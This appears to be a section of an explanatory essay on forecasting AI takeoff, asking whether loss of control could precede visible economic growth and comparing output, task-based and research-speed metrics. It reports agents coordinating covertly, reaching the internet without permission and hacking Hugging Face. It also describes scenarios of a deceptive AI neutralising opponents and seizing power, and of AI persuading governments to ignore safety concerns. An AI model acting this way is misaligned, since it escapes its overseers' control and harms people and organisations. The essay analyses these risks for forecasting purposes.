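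## Whether danger could come before growth, and what else to measure

Fast growth can warn people about dangerous AI only if it comes before they lose control. Daniel Kokotajlo, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, argued in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020) that the growth may well come afterwards. He also rejected the common inference that AI able to transform the world must be at least five years away because AI hasn't yet raised growth. He compared forecasting AI from economic output to forecasting the use of fossil fuels from global temperatures. If he is right, ordinary growth in 2026 is little evidence that dangerous AI is far off.

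### Two effects of the same progress

Kokotajlo cares most about the point of no return, the time after which people can no longer do much to prevent a catastrophe from AI. It could come well before an AI openly acts against anyone, for instance when a company deploys the AI or finishes training it, or even earlier if weaker AI has already made a catastrophe hard to prevent. He expects people to lose their influence gradually.

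Advances in AI cause both faster growth and the point of no return, but the two may need different abilities and take different amounts of time to follow. In the earlier inequality, W was the date when AI first becomes able to double world output in four years, L was the time people take to adopt it, and D was the date when world-ending AI appears. Let M be the time from D to the point of no return. Fast growth begins at W + L, so danger comes first if

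D + M < W + L, or D − W < L − M.

Suppose useful AI appears four years before dangerous AI, which then takes one year to pass the point of no return. People would lose control five years after useful AI appears. If adoption takes six years, growth begins a year after people lose control, too late to warn them. If adoption takes two years, growth begins three years before they lose control.

Kokotajlo puts the burden of proof on anyone who expects the two dates to fall close together. The strength of this argument depends on how closely the dates are linked. Suppose the best guess for both is the same year, and each follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of three years. If the dates are independent, they fall within a year of each other 19% of the time. If their correlation is 0.9, because both depend on how fast AI improves in general, they do so 54% of the time.

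Uncertainty doesn't make danger more likely to come first in either case. The 2020 essay claimed only that the point of no return could come years before growth, years after it, or anywhere in between. In a later review of the essay, Kokotajlo wrote that the point of no return would probably come first. That stronger claim depends on particular routes to danger being shorter than the route to growth.

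### Routes that are shorter than the route to growth

A political or military takeover might be quicker than an economic transformation. Hernán Cortés took two years to conquer Mexico. To speed up the world economy, companies would have to design and test many new products, build factories for them and compete with established firms. A takeover could also be possible while AI is still expensive. A political faction might pay $1 million a day for an AI that is a brilliant strategist, but at that price it couldn't replace ordinary workers.

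An AI with harmful goals might not need to take over if it could persuade governments and companies to keep ignoring the people who want more safeguards. In 2020 Kokotajlo described those people as a tiny group that wrote blog posts, but this has changed. Chan, Winter and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warn in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) that people could lose control of superhuman AI. Even so, the AI might only have to win a narrower argument, such as whether one company's safety method had worked. A company that dismissed the risks could also win that argument itself, using AI as a tool.

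In a cold war between great powers, governments might keep most of the best AI research off the market, so growth would stay ordinary even though the AI could have raised it. Kokotajlo also worried that AI built for persuasion could damage public debate so badly that people could no longer solve the safety problem.

Causing a catastrophe may be easier than raising growth. Chan and colleagues compare viruses with vaccines. AI could speed up the design of both, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture, distribute and administer every dose of a vaccine. Yudkowsky described the same asymmetry, which would exist even if no regulator delayed the vaccine.

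Kokotajlo later added Yudkowsky's objection about regulation to the essay as another way danger could come before growth. The other ways don't depend on regulation, so someone who agrees with Shulman that the law leaves much of the economy open to AI still has to answer them.

An AI good enough at strategy and persuasion to take over a country would also be worth a great deal to companies, which weakens the case that a takeover could come before growth. But even several trillion dollars a year of business would add only a few percent to world output.

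The essay didn't convince Christiano. Kokotajlo reports that Christiano still expected growth to speed up before the point of no return, partly because AI products would have much shorter development cycles than earlier products. Companies could then deploy a system and raise growth in the months or years before a substantially better one existed. This is plausible for software, but less so for products that need new factories.

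### European conquest before industrial growth

Kokotajlo's main historical precedent is European colonialism. By 1700 European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and they dominated the oceans, but world output was still on about the same trend as in antiquity. The Industrial Revolution began around 1760, and growth didn't pick up much until around 1850. Kokotajlo thinks that people outside Europe had passed a point of no return by 1700, because they could do much less to change the outcome than in 1000 or 1500.

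Christiano once described slow takeoff as like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. At that speed, the 150 years between 1700 and 1850 would shrink to between 1.5 and 15 years.

The conquests show that power can shift enormously while total output hardly changes. This is partly because world output nets the winners' gains against the losers' losses, and epidemics killed a large part of the population of the Americas. But the conquests took two centuries, when no economy grew fast by modern standards. They are weaker evidence about AI, which companies are building to sell. Kokotajlo warned against relying heavily on the analogy and took seriously an objection Christiano raised to it.

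### Two scenarios in which the test misleads

Kokotajlo describes a world that fails the doubling test but gives people most of the warning they would want. In this world, weaker systems have already become incredibly profitable, smaller failures have alarmed everyone, and many different groups have powerful AI. The point of no return comes before growth speeds up because new technology takes several years to spread widely enough to affect output, while a deceptive AI needs much less time to neutralise its opponents. Soon after that point, AI research accelerates sharply and growth jumps from 3% to 300% a year.

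In his other scenario, the world passes the test but people get little warning. A government partners with a leading technology company, takes over the country's major computing centres and builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 for each hour of thought. The AI is poor at handling objects but better than people at science and at predicting human behaviour, and it soon neutralises its opposition. It can't transform the economy quickly, because it remains too expensive and needs time to overcome the restrictions people have placed on it. Output therefore doubles over four years before it doubles in one year, but people have already lost control.

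The scenario with the expensive AI now looks harder to sustain. Chan and colleagues cite estimates that the price of running a language model at a given level of performance falls between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. At those rates, a price of $10,000 an hour would fall to between $11 and $1,100 within a year, so restrictions, chip shortages or the time needed to build factories would have to cause most of the delay.

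### When part of the economy becomes nearly free

Even if growth does come first, output may be a poor measure of it. Suppose a basket of goods costs $100, and half of that is spent on things AI can make cheaper. If their price falls tenfold, the basket costs $55, and the same income buys 1.8 times as much. If their price falls ten-thousandfold, the basket costs just over $50, and the same income buys twice as much. The second price fall is a thousand times larger than the first, but it leaves measured real income only about 10% higher.

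Most rich countries update the basket's weights as spending changes. Updating helps only if people buy much more of whatever becomes cheap. The table assumes that production of the other half of the basket stays constant.

| Fall in price of half the basket | Rise in output, fixed basket | Updated weights, elasticity of 1 | Updated weights, elasticity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | × 1.8 | × 3.2 | × 1.5 |
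| 10,000-fold | × 2.0 | × 100 | × 2.0 |

With an elasticity of 0.5, measured GDP growth is nearly the same whether a price falls by a large or an astronomical amount, even with updated weights. This may be right for consumers, since few people could use ten thousand times as many translations. But a research laboratory or an army might do a great deal with ten thousand times as much expert thinking, and that matters more for takeoff.

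The choice of prices can also greatly change measured growth. Suppose AI companies' sales equal 0.1% of world output in two successive years, while the price of a given amount of AI work falls 900-fold, so the companies sell 900 times as much work in the second year. At the first year's prices, the extra work adds about 90% to world output, and at the second year's prices about 0.1%. The first figure is far too high, because hardly anyone would have bought the extra work at the old price. The second gives the extra work almost no value. If the price fell only ninefold, the two figures would be 0.8% and 0.1%.

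Statisticians would also have to notice the fall in prices. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), a paper that builds a price index for AI services, points out that errors in price indexes for information technology directly cause errors in measured real output. It cites research showing that the official index for computer chips understated the fall in prices once manufacturers stopped cutting the list prices of existing models.

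AI that companies use for their own research barely shows up in measured output. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of AI effort for every workday of human labour. The heaviest tenth of users each consumed more than $7,000 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. If 10,000 researchers each used $7,000 of AI a day for 250 days a year, that would total $17.5 billion, about 0.015% of world output. OpenAI doesn't sell this work to anyone, so statisticians see mainly the wages, chips and electricity that go into it. *Evolving the Productivity Equation* (2025) argues more generally that GDP counts what companies trade and can miss how AI transforms work inside them.

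### Measuring what AI could do

Cotra defined transformative AI as software that could make the economy grow ten times faster if people used it wherever it was profitable, so a law against AI doctors wouldn't affect whether software qualified. But nobody can observe this hypothetical growth, so two economists could study the same AI for years and still disagree about whether it qualified. The definition also marks only one date, so measuring the speed of takeoff would need a second threshold, such as AI that could double present growth. Kokotajlo preferred Cotra's definition to waiting for the first one-year doubling, but he later rejected definitions based on potential growth as well, because the abilities that make AI dangerous may differ from those that make it productive.

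Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* measures capability takeoff, the growth of AI's abilities, separately from impact takeoff, the growth of its effects. Regulation can make impact takeoff slower or faster than capability takeoff. If AI improves quickly but governments lift their restrictions over several decades, impact takeoff is slow. If rules block nearly all economic effects until AI forcibly takes power, impact takeoff is the faster of the two. Davidson describes this second scenario, which is Yudkowsky's, as an extreme case of his framework.

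Davidson's main measure for capability runs from when AI could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks to when it could readily do all of them. He weights each task by what people earned from it in 2020. "Readily" means that companies could profitably make the necessary changes within a year if they gave it priority, and that there is enough computing power to replace everyone who does the task. The measure therefore excludes delays caused by regulators and reluctant managers, but still includes some of the practical difficulty of adopting AI.

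Nobody can measure these percentages directly. Davidson admits that such measures may rest on growth-model concepts that have no real counterpart. The weights also pose a practical problem, since a task worth little in 2020 might matter most for building better AI.

Davidson measures the speed of AI's economic impact by how long annual growth takes to rise from 5% to 20%. He chose 5% because it would be clearly abnormal and 20% because he expects people would struggle to keep up at that pace. He also looks at the ratio of each doubling time of world output to the next. This avoids Christiano's sharp boundary, because ratios of 3.9 and 4.1 count as nearly the same. The largest ratio Davidson found in Roodman's data since 3000 BC was 2.7. For AI, he expected a couple of ratios of 3 or 4 and gave more than a 20% chance that one would exceed 8.

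In Davidson's own model, output can fall far behind AI capability. With the stock of machines and the level of technology fixed, an unlimited supply of AI thinking would raise output only about fourfold. Any further increase would require new equipment or inventions, however fast AI capability grew.

### Kokotajlo's five features

Kokotajlo's alternative is to define slow takeoff by the conditions that people hope it will bring. He lists five for the period before the first major point of no return:

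- Smaller AI failures happen first, and people can learn from them.
- The important AI systems differ from one another, instead of being variants of a single model.
- Many more people worry about the risks.
- Many projects contribute to progress, rather than just a few.
- The world has already become strange, with many important changes happening quickly.

These conditions can come without fast growth. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to work alone on separate security tests, coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks and tightened its controls. The incident is the sort of smaller failure Kokotajlo had in mind, and it happened while world output was growing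 by about 3% a year.

He accepted that his definition has no precise rule for deciding the result, but thought it better to sharpen a definition of the right thing than to measure the wrong thing exactly. That is reasonable for planning, but it makes forecasts hard to score, because two of the five conditions might hold while the other three fail. The relevant period would also be hard to identify, since people might not recognise a point of no return until long afterwards, if at all.

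Defining slow takeoff as a takeoff with plenty of warning also creates a logical problem. Christiano's claim that slow takeoff gives people warning is a claim about the world, which could turn out to be false, but under this definition it would be true by definition.

### The speed of AI research

Several recent definitions leave the economy out. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which Kokotajlo helped to write, measures takeoff from AI that can do all of a leading project's coding to superintelligence. An intermediate milestone is AI that can replace all of the project's human researchers. Eli Lifland, who also worked on the model, gave a 30% chance that the whole takeoff would last less than a year and a 60% chance that it would last less than three years. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models,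 measures takeoff from a later point, the superhuman AI researcher.

Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as AI compressing advances that would otherwise take years into months or less. They model software quality, A, with the equation

dA/dt = c × A^(1 + λ − β),

where c is a constant, λ describes how much extra research labour helps and β how much harder new ideas become to find. The equation assumes that AI does all the research, so better software also means more or better researchers. Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β. Their central estimates are 1.40 and 1.01, which makes each doubling of software quality take about 76% as long as the one before.

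If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months, and research would then be more than ten times as fast as at the start. This curve is smooth. No doubling takes less than a quarter as long as the one before, so the curve would easily pass Christiano's rule if the rule applied to software quality instead of output. But in those 17 months, world output growing at 3% a year would rise by about 4%.

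The estimate is very uncertain. It draws on three areas of AI research, and in two of them the plausible range includes values at which progress would slow down. It also ignores possible shortages of computing power and data. Chan and colleagues leave a precise definition of an intelligence explosion to future research.

Measuring research speed largely avoids the objection about regulation, because a company can use AI in its own laboratory without customers or a licence. The main difficulty is getting evidence. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development and that the evidence has to come from inside companies. But *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that most of this evidence comes from researchers at companies with an incentive to emphasise AI's contribution. More automation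 may also be needed just to keep progress at its present pace.

The most thorough outside study so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks on the study and concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI.

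Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, writes that Anthropic's public report in August put the speedup at less than a factor of two, but that in the private version the company also called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

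A company could also report that its staff work several times faster without establishing how fast its AI is improving. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that speeding up researchers' work about fivefold would double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic's own estimate implies that doubling the pace would take a gain of about 40-fold.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose tracking several quantities together, because no single one is enough. These include how researchers spend their time, how many people companies employ and how much of the research budget goes on equipment instead of staff. They suggest that companies report the sensitive figures to governments in confidence, which would help regulators more than the public.

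### The case for keeping output

World output is a better measure than its critics sometimes suggest. Hundreds of statistical agencies and central banks publish or check the figures, and no AI company can redact them. Some governments exaggerate their own growth, but they would struggle to fake a four-year doubling of the world economy. The figures also go back far enough to compare new growth with earlier growth.

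Davidson gives two further reasons to use output. Output is related to military power, technological progress and the total amount civilisation can produce. Growth has also been steady enough that, if it suddenly accelerated and nobody could find another cause, it would be reasonable to attribute the change to AI. People would notice growth of 20% a year in their jobs, their pay and what they can buy, even if they had never heard of a benchmark, but few voters would notice if AI research became twice as fast.

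| Measure | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| World output | Public, and hard to manipulate | Can rise long after AI becomes dangerous |
| Potential growth (Cotra) | Leaves out bans and slow adoption | Nobody can observe it |
| Time from 20% to 100% of tasks (Davidson) | Tracks ability across many kinds of work | Depends on judgements about what AI could do |
| Five features (Kokotajlo) | Covers what matters for safety | Has no clear rule for deciding the result |
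| Speed of AI research | Can change before any product reaches customers | Companies hold most of the evidence |

Economic output is most useful for judging a forecast afterwards. Davidson concedes that economic signs may appear only long after AI develops dangerous abilities, so output gives poor warning of danger. Research speed could give earlier warning, but only if companies let outsiders see the figures.

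### Short timelines and the doubling test

In a later comment, Kokotajlo still expected a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition. He thought recent progress had made this more likely, because he now expected superintelligence sooner. For takeoff to be slow, AI that is powerful but weaker than superintelligence would have to be in wide use for long enough to double output. There is little time for that if superintelligence is only a few years away.

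The arithmetic supports him. If the IMF's forecasts are right and the first one-year doubling begins at the start of 2029, world output would have to grow by 81% in 2028 alone to pass the test.

Revenue trends support the same conclusion without assuming superintelligence. In December 2025, AI Futures Project estimated that the leading AI companies' revenue was about $20 billion a year and growing 4.1-fold annually, above the limit of about threefold in Christiano's simple model. If that growth continued, revenue would reach $100 trillion a year around the end of 2031. But AI Futures Project gives this method limited weight because every earlier fast-growing technology industry has eventually levelled off.

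Kokotajlo's argument also assumes that superintelligence would soon make output double within a year. If new factories and power stations took several years to build, weaker AI and the early work of superintelligence could together double output over four years before the first one-year doubling. The takeoff would then count as slow by Christiano's test, even if much of that growth came after people had lost control.
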